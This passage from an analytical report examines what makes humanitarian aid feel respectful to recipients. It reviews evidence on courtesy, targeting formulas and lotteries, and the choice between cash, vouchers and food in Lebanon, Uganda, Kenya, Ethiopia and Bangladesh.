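Recipients praised modest things. A 30-year-old Rohingya woman told Mosel and Holloway's team that she felt dignified when aid workers spoke calmly, listened to what she needed and were honest about whether they could help. Others mentioned staff who stopped by their homes to ask how they were. The woman's mention of honesty suggests that a refusal can be respectful. For some of Kandiwal's interviewees, a yes upheld a person's dignity and a no with harsh words damaged it. It is unclear whether they would find a polite no respectful.

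Displaced Colombians wanted staff to treat them as adults. Men, especially indigenous men, objected to condescension and to being left out of decisions about their families' future. Staff could also offend people by not believing them. Some Colombians had walked barefoot for days as they fled, saving their shoes so that they could reach a city looking presentable and keep their dignity. Officials noticed that the shoes were not worn down and suspected fraud.

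### The experiment with names and appointments

If recipients value greetings and consideration, the obvious thing is to use people's names and let them choose a time. IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* describes a test of both in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi. Researchers sent text messages to 2,000 people, inviting them to a session the next day at the laboratory of the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics, a research organisation. They randomly assigned each person to one of three messages:

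- a standard invitation;
- an invitation that addressed the person by name;
- an invitation with the person's name and a choice of times.

Only 239 people came. Researchers reminded them of the message they had received, then measured their wellbeing and their self-efficacy, meaning their belief in their ability to manage things. They also measured altruism with a "dictator game", in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Neither the name nor the choice of time made a significant difference to any of these measures or to attendance, which was between 10.5% and 13% in each group.

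In *A dignity framework for respectful development*, Wein, Lanthorn and Fischer present a test like this as the last of three experiments and conclude that "low-effort actions" of this kind don't improve such outcomes. They worry that the aid sector supports superficial gestures because they are easy. IDinsight also reports a survey of 407 staff of American non-profits, in which 64% thought their organisation would probably commit to always addressing people by name, the most popular of the suggested changes.

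The experiment is weaker evidence against courtesy than it appears, because the outcomes listed do not include whether people felt respected. IDinsight writes in its introduction that small acts "don't make much difference to the receiver's experience", but attendance and generosity do not measure whether the receiver felt well or badly treated. One text message is unlikely to change someone's wellbeing, and a person can appreciate a polite greeting without becoming more generous to strangers.

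The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect on attendance. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 3.5 percentage points between two of them. A real rise from 10.5% to 13% would mean nearly a quarter more people attending, but it would have been indistinguishable from chance in this study.

The invitation was also to a laboratory rather than a food distribution, and the people who got the standard message were not facing a day of waiting in the sun. For someone in Palorinya who would otherwise stand in line until the next morning, a reliable appointment would be a large practical benefit, hardly a "small act". Sandy wanted somebody to recognise her, and a name in a text message falls short of that because anyone with a list of phone numbers can insert it.

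The result should discourage organisations from expecting much from personalised messages, but it offers little evidence about how a clerk should greet people. It is easier to reconcile with the interviews if courtesy and insult do not have equal and opposite effects. When the same 239 people described times someone had disrespected them, they listed annoyance, disgust, anger and sadness. Those who experienced more disrespect were also less happy and felt less empowered, although unhappy people may notice or remember more slights. If insults affect people more than courtesy does, an organisation with limited time for training should teach staff not to shout at recipients before teaching them to use recipients' names.

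Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the way staff greet people affects whether recipients feel respected. They could randomly vary the greeting from day to day at real distributions and have outsiders question recipients afterwards. A report from the Pulte Institute for Global Development, which aims to select promising practices for further testing, still describes a "major open research question" in this field.

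### Bringing aid to the door

Recipients in Bangladesh, Lebanon and the Philippines went further and suggested delivering aid to people's homes. This would deal with most of the complaints about queues, because nobody would have to lose a day, stand among unrelated men, fight for a place or wait in public. Mosel and Holloway note that many humanitarian guidelines already recommend home delivery, but that organisations don't do it systematically.

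The cost is probably the main reason, though they give no figures for it. In the earlier illustration, staff needed about eight hours to serve 500 households from a queue. Home visits of ten minutes each, including travel, would take them 83 hours. Recipients would save nearly 2,000 hours, so the change could be well worth it overall, but whoever pays the staff would see a tenfold increase in labour. The trade-off is harsher early in a crisis. Aid workers in Bangladesh admitted that dignity had often come second at the start, when they were trying to save lives and treat as many people as possible.

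Of the American non-profit staff in IDinsight's survey, 39% agreed that they would insist on more respectful treatment even if their organisation served fewer people as a result, 18% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The choice was hypothetical, and the staff would not have been the people who lost services.

It is less clear whether donors would pay for more respectful aid, because the two publications on the subject disagree. *The Dignity Report* describes an online experiment in which 660 people said they would raise a hypothetical donation from $64 to $82 if a charity's effort to be more respectful meant that it served 10% fewer people. *A dignity framework for respectful development* concludes that individual donors are not willing to compensate charities for such costly efforts. The second conclusion looks safer, because the increase in the experiment was hypothetical and statistically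 weak, and the same participants were less inclined to recommend the effort once they knew it would reduce the number of people served.

Home delivery would also not suit everyone. Between 95% and 98% of the people displaced around Marawi were staying in houses, mostly with relatives, spread over a wide area, and officials had trouble keeping track of them. Where women observe *purdah*, a male stranger at the door could be as unwelcome as queuing with men, so it would matter who made the delivery. Neighbours who see a van outside a house can also learn that the household receives aid, just as they would if they saw someone from it in a queue.

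Five of the 14 people in the Perth study relied on food charity because they were homeless. Recipients in the study asked for more vans, an assurance that each would carry enough food for everybody, and inviting places to sit down and eat, preferably without a queue.

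## Why does the choice of who gets aid cause resentment?

Shorter queues and home delivery help only the people an organisation has already chosen. The choice itself causes bitter complaints. People may object to being left out, to not knowing why, or to having to prove that they are poor, which can hurt even when they succeed. Fixing one of these grievances can leave the others unresolved or make them worse.

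### Ways of choosing

Organisations mostly use five methods, often in combination:

- They can choose by category, such as disabled people or families with young children. In Marawi, renters from the worst-hit area could not get housing support because they had not owned their homes.
- They can rely on community leaders, who know people's circumstances. Around Jalalabad, leaders called Maliks often distribute aid, and residents who don't know how the choice was made accuse them of corruption.
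- They can use a proxy means test, which replaces local knowledge with a formula.
- They can hold a lottery, either among everyone or among people who have met some other condition.
- They can give to everyone in a place, which leaves only the question of who belongs there.

### How a formula can pick the wrong household

To build a proxy means test, researchers record what a sample of households spends and work out which visible traits go with low spending. The aid organisation then applies the formula to every household in its files, including those nobody has visited. Formulas that estimate poverty from phone records work on the same principle. In Lebanon, the formula used profiles of refugee households from 2014 to 2016. Families were eligible for cash if they lived below a "survival minimum" of $435 a month for a household of five, or $87 a person.

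Suppose a formula starts at $120 a person, subtracts $8 for each household member, and adds $20 if the household rents a flat instead of living in a tent. The weights are invented, but the $87 cut-off is the one used in Lebanon.

| Household | Predicted spending per person | Decision | Actual spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people in a flat | $120 − $40 + $20 = $100 | No cash | $65 |
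| Six people in a tent | $120 − $48 = $72 | Cash | $90 |

Suppose a formula for allocating aid selects a family living in a tent over a family living in a flat. The family in the flat is poorer because the father has hurt his back and lost his job, and they are borrowing to pay the rent. The family in the tent has two grown sons working on building sites. The formula may be right about most families in flats and tents, but it doesn't include injuries or sons' wages. The neighbours know about both, so the decision looks to them like incompetence or favouritism. Adding injuries to the formula would correct this mistake, but somebody would then have to ask the father for proof of his injury.

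Airbel Impact Lab's *Community Consultation on Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance Targeting* found that Syrians in Lebanon considered debt, working skills and household members with special needs, as well as family size and shelter, when judging vulnerability. They also saw vulnerability as something that changes. A formula applied to old records will miss recent changes, such as a job lost last month.

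### "Just based on luck"

Much of the exclusion in Lebanon came from limited funding rather than the formula's mistakes. A perfect formula would have chosen recipients better but left out just as many people. In 2017, only 17% of displaced Syrians received cash from UNHCR, although nearly 70% of those registered with it were eligible. The cash therefore reached between about a quarter and a little over a third of those eligible, depending on whether the 17% refers to registered refugees or to all of the estimated 1.5 million Syrians in the country.

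Mosel and Holloway report that almost none of the Syrians interviewed felt they understood how organisations chose recipients. Many said that selection was "just based on luck", or that the UN had picked names at random. A woman in Bar Elias was sad to see better-off families receive aid, and felt discriminated against. A woman in Shatila with a young child got nothing, while families with a husband able to work got help. A man in Tripoli said that giving aid to some people and not to others was degrading and made him "feel like a beggar".

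Resentment of this kind can also change how people behave. Another man in Tripoli told Grandi and colleagues that he had not registered with UNHCR because he wanted to leave it to people in real need. Then friends told him that many people far better off than him were benefiting, and he thought he might as well register too.

Surveys suggest that such suspicions were common. Grandi and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Ground Truth Solutions in which 46% of respondents said cash transfers were not fair or transparent. Ground Truth Solutions' *Refugee perceptions in Lebanon* (2017) reports that in July of that year interviewers asked the question of 393 Syrian and Palestinian refugees who knew about the transfers, and one in three answered "not at all". The question combines fairness and transparency, so someone who thinks the rules are fair but secret has no good way to answer.

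People can benefit from a selection and still think it unfair. In Beirut, half of the refugees surveyed had received cash, but none gave a positive answer about its fairness. In North Lebanon, 68% of those surveyed had received cash and most answers were favourable, which fits the simpler explanation that people call the system fair if they get money and unfair if they don't. The regional samples were small.

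When interviewers asked why the transfers were unfair, 47% of those who answered named discrimination or favouritism, 32% said the cash did not reach everyone, and only 4% named a lack of information. Explaining the rules might still satisfy more people than that 4%, because people who don't know how households are chosen may assume favouritism. In group discussions two months earlier, refugees had said they did not know why some households got aid and others did not, and their main recommendation was to explain the choice more clearly.

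More recent evidence suggests that many households are too similar for the formula to separate them reliably. Development Pathways, a social policy consultancy, cites a 2022 evaluation of the cash programme in Lebanon in which about 90% of refugee households counted as "severely vulnerable". When nearly everybody is in the lowest group, ranking within it depends on small differences in predicted spending, so selection is close to luck. The consultancy argues that these decisions feel arbitrary to the people affected.

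### The lantern next door

Unequal aid does not always cause resentment. Rohingya refugees understood why a family with twice as many members got twice as much food. They did not understand why it also got an extra lantern or floor mat, since every family had a house and needed those things. They reasonably thought that food should be shared by the person and household goods by the house. An organisation may have had a good reason to do otherwise, since ten people need more floor mats than five, but the refugees did not know of one.

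Those interviews took place in 2018. *Rohingya Camps* (Zonaid, 2026) reports that cuts to UN food rations are now spreading hunger in the camps. People who are short of food may be less tolerant of differences in aid, even when they understand the reasons for them.

The extra lantern seems to have caused more trouble between neighbours than between recipients and the organisations that handed it out. Only 28% of the Rohingya interviewed had the same neighbours as in Myanmar, so many of these relationships were new and fragile. Around Marawi, too, unclear rules led to jealousy between neighbours and even relatives. Several aid schemes overlapped there. Flood victims, for instance, got food and cash at once but might not qualify for household goods or paid work.

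People left out of aid resent neighbours who received it because they see a neighbour's lantern every evening but rarely meet whoever drew up the list. Blaming a neighbour may also be safer than blaming an organisation that could stop their rations. Because poor households borrow from each other, a family passed over by the formula for choosing recipients might also lose a neighbour's help. A UN worker in Lebanon said the formula had created tensions between people "who live together and share funds".

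In some places, people blame others besides their neighbours. Afghans blamed the Maliks, and many Syrians accused NGOs of stealing or wasting money raised in their name. The evidence that anger falls mainly on neighbours is strongest for the Rohingya, but even that evidence is the researchers' interpretation of interviews rather than a count.

Many recipients would prefer no selection at all. When Grandi and colleagues took their first findings back to 20 Syrians, 14 said everyone should get the same, whatever their situation. A study of Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines in 2013, cited by Mosel and Holloway, found that people generally wanted to end targeting.

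Aid workers in Lebanon replied that targeting was the fairest use of too little money. An organisation that can pay $150 each to 17% of households could pay only about $25 each if it divided the money among all of them. Equal shares might keep the peace between neighbours, but they would not pay anyone's rent. It is unclear whether the 14 would still have chosen equal shares if they had seen those figures.

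### Why organisations keep the rules to themselves

Organisations that don't explain how they choose who gets aid are mainly afraid of fraud. They worry that if people know which answers bring aid, they will give those answers. The rules are also hard to explain. One UN worker asked how anybody could meaningfully explain a cut-off to two families that look alike but fall on opposite sides of it. The founder of a Syrian NGO found trying to explain its criteria exhausting, because people did not believe the staff and accused them of stealing the relief fund.

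According to the *Community Based Targeting Report*, a study of Syrian refugees in Lebanon, agencies had not shared the formula for choosing who got aid with the refugees or even with their own field staff. The staff an excluded family was most likely to meet therefore could not have told them why they were excluded. Some refugees asked for a thorough study of who was most in need, unaware that the UN did one every year and published the results online.

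The worry about fraud is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than others. A family can easily say it ate less than it did, but it would find it harder to fake having three children or a disability such as a missing leg. An organisation could therefore announce that large families and disabled people come first without revealing every question or how much each answer counts. Keeping the questions secret doesn't work well anyway, because refugees answer them repeatedly. One aid worker said that people had learned what to say when asked what they had eaten in the last 24 hours, and didn't blame them for it.

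In a small study in one city, displaced Colombians found it hard to understand why women or disabled people should come first. But if somebody explained the priority clearly, they did not feel that being left out threatened their dignity. This suggests that people do not resent every rule that excludes them.

The Colombians were judging a simple rule with a moral reason behind it. Few people would find "Your predicted spending was $88 and the limit was $87" a satisfying explanation. Formulas are hard to explain, but that is a better argument for simpler rules than for secret ones, even if a simpler rule picks out the poor slightly less accurately. Watfa Najdi, a researcher at the American University of Beirut, also argues that more systematic and transparent targeting could help ease the tensions in Lebanon.

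Explaining a decision does not help if people reject the reason. One Syrian was told that his mother and sister had lost their aid because there was no funding. He did not believe this was the real reason and thought somebody had made a mistake. "But this is not our fault," he said of the missing money. A woman in Chad knew that a household needed five people to get a shelter, but she objected that this rule shut out young people whose parents had died.

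### Having to prove it

An organisation can select people by need only if somebody can see that need, and many recipients are trying to hide their poverty. Syrians insisted that they were not beggars, and some said they could provide for their own families. For people like them, a detailed interview about what they ate yesterday can be humiliating even if it leads to a payment. It is worse if the interviewer doubts their answers, as Colombian officials doubted the people whose shoes were not worn down.

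A formula can select families for aid using information on file, without staff inspecting their homes. In Lebanon, using one reduced the number of home visits, which were slow and costly and put families whom staff could not reach at a disadvantage. But many Syrians disliked the change. They felt that UNHCR could not understand their situation without seeing it, and they were confused when it added or removed families without speaking to them. A woman in Beirut even wanted staff to check with landlords and neighbours.

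This suggests that people who think they have a strong case may prefer an intrusive visit to a decision by someone who has never met them. Others would find it unbearable to have their landlord questioned. An organisation could visit only those who ask for it, for example as a way to appeal against the formula.

### The lottery in Kiryandongo

A programme in Uganda avoided almost all of these causes of resentment. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash, set out to pay $1,000 to each of the roughly 10,000 households in Kiryandongo, a settlement where refugees had given aid providers low scores for respect. It also paid about 5,000 Ugandan households nearby. It could not pay everyone at once, partly because so much money might have pushed up prices, so it divided the refugees into 24 groups and paid them in turn.

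The organisers assigned households to groups by public lottery, according to IDinsight, which evaluated the programme. A computer could have done this cheaply, but the settlement had more than 15 ethnic groups, some with tensions left over from the war in South Sudan, and the organisers worried that a hidden procedure would arouse suspicion. Staff first held events around the settlement to explain the draw and act it out. Each household's representative then drew one of 24 numbered ping-pong balls from a cloth-covered bucket.

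Community leaders had declined to draw numbers for other people, since anyone who got a late number would be unhappy with them. Staff also put each ball back after the draw so that nobody would arrive to find only number 22 left.

About 90% of the people surveyed called the lottery fair, and 85% said it was the fairest approach possible. Those with late numbers were less positive but accepted the result better than the organisers had expected. These figures may somewhat overstate how fair people thought the lottery was, because IDinsight had helped to run it and surveyed people who were still due to receive $1,000.

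IDinsight's *Dignity and Cash* draws on 61 interviews and one focus group with South Sudanese refugees and Ugandans. Most thought GiveDirectly's programme was fair, but they still wanted to know more about why it paid people in groups and how it selected recipients, particularly among the Ugandans. IDinsight (2023) reports some frustration over how poorly the charity had explained the payments to Ugandan neighbours. There was less to explain to the refugees, since all of them would be paid.

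When people in Lebanon said "luck" decided who got aid, they were accusing the programme of failing, because it was supposed to find the neediest and its choices looked random. In Kiryandongo, most people accepted that luck decided when they were paid. GiveDirectly had promised them only an equal chance at an early date, and they could see that it kept this promise because they drew from the bucket themselves. Nobody had to look poor to take part, and people with a bad draw still got aid, only later.

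That last difference, that nobody in Kiryandongo drew a ball that meant no money, is probably the most important, and it limits what other programmes can learn from the lottery. To find out how people react to losing a draw, researchers could use a public draw in some Lebanese districts and the formula in others, then ask winners and losers in both whether the choice was fair. But a draw would ignore real differences in need. The family with the injured father would have the same chance of aid as the family with two sons at work. An accurate formula would give the injured father's family a better chance than that, but a draw would still give them a better chance than they got in the example.

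## Do recipients prefer cash, and does it feel more respectful?

GiveDirectly gave households in Kiryandongo money, which many aid workers think is more respectful than other kinds of aid. Mosel and Holloway's team heard in Lebanon that "cash is dignity." Recipients often agree. But most recipients in a large Ethiopian programme wanted at least some of their aid as food, and in an experiment in Nairobi fewer people came to collect money than groceries.

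### Why many recipients want cash

When the team asked 38 Syrians in Lebanon whether they preferred cash or goods, 37 said cash was always better. They said it made them more independent, they did not have to stand in line for it, and they could use it for rent and debts. Being able to pay for these can also be a matter of dignity. A man in Tripoli said he hated asking friends and family for support, and money for rent saves someone like him from having to ask.

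GiveDirectly's *Cash, goods, or services?* (2014) reports an even larger majority, with 95% of 428 randomly selected recipients in Kenya saying they would rather have cash than goods or services. GiveDirectly has an interest in this answer because it gives cash. Its own staff recorded the answers by phone from people who had received its money and may have hoped for more, so the true figure could well be lower.

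Some people preferred cash because they wanted to do several small things instead of one big one, or to save some money for future problems. Others wanted to judge quality for themselves. One man took pride in walking with his wife to the mobile-money agent to withdraw the cash. A different charity had let villagers choose between pigs and chickens, and another recipient, who got a pig pen from it, said, "If I had wanted a pig pen, I would have just bought one."

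A few people mentioned things they would have been embarrassed to ask for. One said that couples need items such as underpants but would be ashamed to ask a charity for them, and another would not have felt free to ask for a blanket. Even when an organisation offers a long list of goods, recipients have to tell somebody which ones they lack, whereas with cash they can choose in private.

Recipients lose some of the privacy that cash gives them if they have to collect it in public. Displaced Colombians liked being able to make their own decisions with cash, but the long queues for it undermined their dignity. Many Syrians said that even families lucky enough to get cash often couldn't cover their needs with it.

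### Who would rather have goods

Rohingya refugees disagreed about cash. New arrivals in the Bangladeshi camps wanted it because they could buy what their families needed and nothing would go to waste. People who had lived in the camps for more than ten years preferred goods after discussing it, because they thought goods were more reliable and worried that the local shops would run out. In Nayapara, another of the camps, refugees overwhelmingly preferred cash, but this is little evidence that cash felt respectful, since they wanted it mainly because local residents and some aid workers charged them rent for land or demanded bribes.

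People displaced from Marawi preferred cash to food parcels because it let them buy a wider range of food. But for repairing their houses, they preferred building materials, because they thought officials might steal money but would not take materials.

The best evidence that many people prefer food comes from Ethiopia. The Productive Safety Net Programme there supports about eight million people who are chronically short of food, most of them in return for work on public projects. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2018), in *Payment modality preferences*, analysed five rounds of surveys covering more than 3,600 households. Interviewers asked what proportion of the payment people would like in cash and what proportion in kind. The answers, in percent, were:

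| Wanted | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only food | 37 | 60 | 46 | 44 | 40 |
| A mixture | 46 | 30 | 42 | 47 | 48 |
| Only cash | 17 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Hirvonen and Hoddinott stress in the published version of the paper that no more than 17% wanted only cash in any year. This was despite the extra trouble of collecting food. In 2014, 29% of people who collected food had to sleep at the collection point, compared with 8% of those who collected cash.

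The jump in 2008 suggests why. The programme paid either three kilos of grain or a fixed sum for each day's work. Food prices soared that year, and although the daily sum had risen from 6 to 8 birr, it bought only about half as much grain as before. People paid in food still got three kilos. Food therefore protected people against rising prices, and very poor households need that protection most.

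When a later survey asked people for their reasons, 59% of those who wanted at least some food said the cash would not buy as much grain. Of those who wanted at least some cash, 51% said it would buy more grain. Both groups mostly wanted more grain but disagreed about whether food aid or cash would provide it. A government could probably persuade many of those who wanted food to accept cash by raising the payment whenever food prices rose.

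Price is not the only reason some recipients prefer food. About 22% of those who wanted food said that cash is more easily misused, since it can be gone in a day while a sack of grain lasts for weeks. People with good salaries put money into savings accounts they can't easily touch for much the same reason, so it would be condescending to treat this answer as proof that poor people can't handle money.

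People also tend to prefer the kind of aid they already receive. Ethiopian households that had received only food were about 18 percentage points more likely to favour food than similar households that had received only cash. Hirvonen and Hoddinott cite a trial in Ecuador in which 77% of people who got cash wanted only cash, and 55% of people who got food wanted only food. People may like what they know, or they may fear that asking for something else will end the programme. Either way, the figures from Lebanon and GiveDirectly are weaker evidence that recipients prefer cash, because cash was the main form of aid the Syrians knew and all of GiveDirectly's respondents had received it.

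### Vouchers and the cost of a restriction

A voucher is meant to be nearly as convenient as cash while controlling what people buy. Refugees in Kalobeyei, a settlement in north-western Kenya, each received 1,400 Kenyan shillings (about $14) a month through a SIM card, which they could spend only on food from licensed shops. Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, call this a restricted cash transfer, but it worked as a voucher.

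Such rules might understandably offend recipients. The Kenyan authorities had imposed them because they feared that money for refugees could end up financing terrorism. Other organisations restrict transfers to keep people from buying alcohol or tobacco. A mother whose card will not pay for soap can reasonably conclude that somebody expects her to waste or misuse the money. If only certain shops accept the card, it is also harder for her to go elsewhere when a shopkeeper overcharges her.

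A food voucher is as useful as cash to a household that would otherwise spend at least that much of its own money on food. If a household earns 10,000 shillings a month and would spend 6,000 of it on food, a 4,000-shilling food voucher lets it spend 4,000 shillings of its wages on other things. But hardly anyone in Kalobeyei could do this, because only 5.9% of adults had earned an income and most families depended entirely on the transfer. To buy anything except food, they had to buy food and then sell or swap it. In one month, 69% of households with restricted transfers resold food for cash.

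Suppose a family needs 1,000 shillings for charcoal, soap and medicine, about what these households spent each month on non-food items. Shops sold maize for 49 shillings a kilo, but refugees who resold it got 40. To raise the 1,000 shillings, the family has to buy 25 kilos for 1,225 shillings and resell them, losing 225. Wheat flour lost 38% of its value on resale, so a family that resold flour instead would have to buy about 1,613 shillings' worth and would lose about 613.

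For a family of six with 8,400 shillings a month, these losses are 3% to 7% of everything it receives. Even losses of this size matter, because 73% of the households surveyed were already severely short of food.

The resale price was low because many people had food to sell and few had cash to buy it. In Siu and colleagues' model, it is

resale price = shop price × W ÷ (γ × T)

where W is the total income of people with jobs, T is the total value of the transfers, and γ is the amount that people on transfers want to spend on other things for every shilling they spend on food. The resale price can't rise above the shop price, since buyers would simply go to the shop. If transfers total 1,000,000 shillings, γ is 0.2 and wages total 160,000, food resells at 80% of its shop price. If wages double, the loss disappears. A restriction therefore costs recipients most where nearly everyone around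 them is poor too.

In June 2019, the World Food Programme lifted the restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement, while households in the neighbouring area kept the restricted transfer. The two groups make a fairly good comparison because refugees had not chosen where to live and the groups were similar in most respects. Five months later, households with unrestricted money were 10 percentage points less likely to resell food, spent about 25% more on things other than food, and were somewhat more satisfied with their lives.

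They also spent about 109 shillings a month more on alcohol, tobacco, soft drinks and meals out. Supporters of restrictions were therefore right that some money would go on things donors dislike, but the extra was little more than a dollar per household. Calories, variety of diet and food insecurity did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the restriction had helped anyone eat better.

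The result for life satisfaction is less certain than the others. It lost statistical significance in one check that did not control for the interviewer, and the interviewer alone accounted for 38% of the variation in the answers. The survey also did not establish whether people felt more respected.

### When a shopkeeper holds the card

In that part of Kalobeyei, only 39% of the people with unrestricted money said they preferred it to restricted money, although lifting the restriction should have made almost everybody better off. Another 59% thought the two arrangements were much the same, and 89% of households had never withdrawn any cash.

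The reason was debt. Of all the households surveyed, 89% owed money to a food shop, and nearly all of these said a shopkeeper was holding their SIM card or bank card as security. Most had also handed over their PIN. When the transfer arrived, the shopkeeper took it, and the family continued to receive food on credit. One South Sudanese man, who said he was sometimes given rotten fish and beans but could not go elsewhere, told the researchers, "It is sometimes like we are in a prison."

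But the same shopkeepers were many families' only protection against disaster. One woman explained that if there was no food in the house, the shop owner could not refuse to give credit. Refugees borrowed when somebody fell ill, when thieves took their food, and when the transfer was late. It was due on the 10th of the month, but about 30% of the time it arrived after the 15th. Paying on time might therefore have done more for the freedom of some families who no longer held their cards than letting them use the cards to buy soap.

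Vouchers can also work reasonably well. *Comparing Cash and Voucher Transfers in a Humanitarian Context* (Aker, 2016) and J-PAL's summary of the same name describe a trial with 474 displaced people in the Democratic Republic of Congo that compared cash with vouchers of equal value. People with vouchers bought different things, but they ate no worse and were no worse off by other measures, partly because they could resell some of what they bought. Cash was still better because it cost less to provide. According to Aker's earlier version, *Cash or Coupons?* (2013), families who received cash could also save some of it, but cash helps only where people can get to a market.

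Recipients may mind a voucher less if somebody deals with their complaints. Ground Truth Solutions' *Community reflections* (2022) quotes a youth leader in El-Miskin, a camp in north-eastern Nigeria. He said that when vendors brought poor food or the vouchers did not work, people reported it and saw changes immediately. The man in Kalobeyei had also complained, but only to the shopkeeper he owed money to.

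### Does it help to get what you wanted?

If cash feels respectful because people can choose, then people who get the kind of aid they value most should benefit more than people who don't. A trial in rural Kenya tested this. Its registration, *Evaluating the impact of recipient choice in aid provision* (Shapiro, 2017), sets out a plan to divide 3,000 people into three groups, each with its own programme:

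- training from agricultural experts, which cost $15 a person;
- seeds and fertiliser, which cost $35 or $75 depending on the area;
- 25 vaccinated chicks with feed and advice, which cost $120.

Before anyone received aid, researchers worked out how much cash each person would value as much as the programme. Suppose one woman would accept $80 instead of the chicks, while her neighbour would want $150. Since the chicks cost $120, the first woman would prefer that amount in cash and the second would prefer the chicks. A computer then randomly assigned each person either chicks or $120.

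*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019) reports that, six months later, people who had received what they valued more did not consume more, own more, have more secure food, feel better or feel more autonomous than the rest. The trial was large enough to rule out effects of any meaningful size. Cash and the programmes also had similar effects on people's material circumstances, but people who had received cash felt more autonomous and respected than those who had received a programme.

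Oddly, cash made people feel more respected, even though getting what they valued most did not make them feel more autonomous. People may appreciate the decisions they make after receiving aid, rather than getting what they originally wanted. Someone with $120 can keep making decisions for weeks, while someone with 25 chicks has to look after them. People may also be bad at predicting what will be useful to them, especially if they have never kept poultry.

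More importantly, nobody in this trial chose which aid they got. A woman who wanted cash and received it did so by chance, not because anyone had deferred to her. Shapiro measured how much people valued each option instead of letting them pick, because an organisation could use such valuations to compare many programmes with different costs. The trial is therefore good evidence against expecting large benefits from matching aid to people's stated valuations, but much weaker evidence about how people feel when an organisation asks what they want and then gives it to them. In the earlier experiment in Kibera, people did have a real choice, but only over something trivial, the time of their appointment.

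### Groceries or money in Kibera

Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024) found in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?* that money can put people off. They also worked in Kibera with the Busara Center, and recruited 500 people who often did not have enough to eat. More than half had at some point gone a whole day without food. Half of the 500 received a text message offering food, and half received one offering money to buy food. Each offer was worth 600 shillings, about $5 or two days' income. The food was maize flour, sugar and cooking oil, and people had to collect both kinds of aid the same way.

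Of the 250 people offered food, 241 replied that they wanted it and 219 collected it. Of the 250 offered money, 234 replied that they wanted it and 199 collected it. The gap of 20 people in collection, or 8 percentage points, is unlikely to be pure chance, although with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14.5 points.

Afterwards, interviewers phoned people and asked for the first ten words that came to mind about how the offer had made them feel about themselves. In the food group, 141 of 238 people used at least one word such as "loved", "respected" or "valued", compared with 120 of 243 in the money group. Only one person in the food group and six in the money group mentioned shame or embarrassment. These numbers may be low because the interviewers worked for the organisation that had given them the aid.

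A desire for privacy can't explain the result. People had to carry the food home in a bag that neighbours could see, but they could put the money in a pocket. If being seen was what bothered them, more people should have come for the money.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The messages did not say how much the aid was worth. "Maize flour, sugar and cooking oil" gives people some idea of what they would be walking to collect, but "money" could mean a tiny sum. A text message offering free money may also look more like fraud than one offering food. Telling everyone the value in advance would have solved the first problem, and offering the aid in person might have reduced the second.

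### Money from a charity and money from a government

Kassirer and colleagues explain the gap with a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who distinguishes several basic kinds of relationship, including sharing and exchange. In a sharing relationship, people give according to need without keeping accounts, as families do at a meal. In an exchange relationship, people expect something of equal value in return, as in a shop.

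According to the theory, people associate food with sharing and money with exchange. Someone who accepts groceries from a charity can therefore feel like a member of a community that looks after its own. Someone who accepts money is more likely to feel that she ought to give something back. Because she has nothing to give, she would feel like a "needy person" and be ashamed.

To test this, the researchers asked Americans online to imagine that the pandemic had left them at risk of going hungry and that a charity was offering help. In an experiment with 588 people, those offered food rated their willingness to accept it at 5.94 out of 7 on average, and those offered money at 5.10. The money group also expected to feel more ashamed and less cared for. In two further experiments, people offered money felt a weaker sense of belonging and agreed more strongly with statements such as "I am a poor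 person".

If the theory is right, money should cause less shame when people feel they have already paid for it. Most Americans have paid taxes, and some have served on juries, so they may regard government money as a fair return. In the last experiment, 764 people imagined an offer from either a charity or the American government. These are their average ratings out of 7:

| Offer | Willingness to accept | Shame and similar feelings | Feeling cared for and valued |
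|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 | 4.99 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 | 4.66 |
| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 | 4.37 |
| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

People were clearly less willing to take money than food from a charity, but about equally willing to take either from the government. Of the four combinations, government money caused the least shame. It also made people feel the least cared for, but they still wanted it. Evidently people can feel comfortable with aid that does little to make them feel cared for, provided they think it is owed to them.

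The theory correctly predicted that the gap would shrink. But the same result would follow if people simply see government benefits as a right and charity as a favour. The young woman in Bar Elias who said that aid was hers by right had paid no taxes to the UN, so its money should embarrass her if only exchange matters, but need not if feeling entitled is enough. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of respondents that the law entitles them to the money, and then comparing lifelong taxpayers with recent arrivals.

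The American answers have other weaknesses. People were predicting how they would feel, and at most about a third of those in any of the experiments had ever been in a similar situation. The differences in shame were small, around 0.3 of a point on the seven-point scale, and in the last experiment the difference between charity food and charity money could have been due to chance. People who expected more shame were less willing to accept, but the researchers randomised only the offer, so they can't be sure that shame was the reason. People who dislike an offer for some other reason may also report more shame about it.

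The Kenyan and American experiments each involved a single offer. Shame might fade by the third monthly payment, or grow as people came to see themselves as dependent. It might also depend on how the charity words the offer. $5 is also a small amount to collect in person, and few people in Kibera would have stayed home if the money had covered three months' rent, however awkward they felt.

### Why someone might prefer cash but not collect it

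The 37 Syrians and the people Kassirer and colleagues studied in Kibera were answering different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Syrians compared cash with goods, whereas each person in Kibera saw only one offer and had to decide whether to go and get it. A woman in Kibera might have preferred 600 shillings to a bag of flour and still have felt too awkward to collect the money. She would then have lowered the turnout for cash even though she would have chosen it in a survey.

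Preferences are also a poor guide to whether aid feels respectful. Most Ethiopians who wanted food chose it because of how much grain they would end up with. Shame about unearned money probably doesn't explain their choice, since most of them were working for their payments. Ethiopian recipients also reported similar treatment at food and cash collection points. In 2014, 66% of those who collected food said that staff had treated them courteously, compared with 71% of those who collected cash. Two years earlier, the figure for food was slightly higher than the figure for cash. In Nigeria, recipients told Ground Truth Solutions that respect meant shade, short waits and staff who asked their advice, all of which an organisation can provide whatever it hands out.

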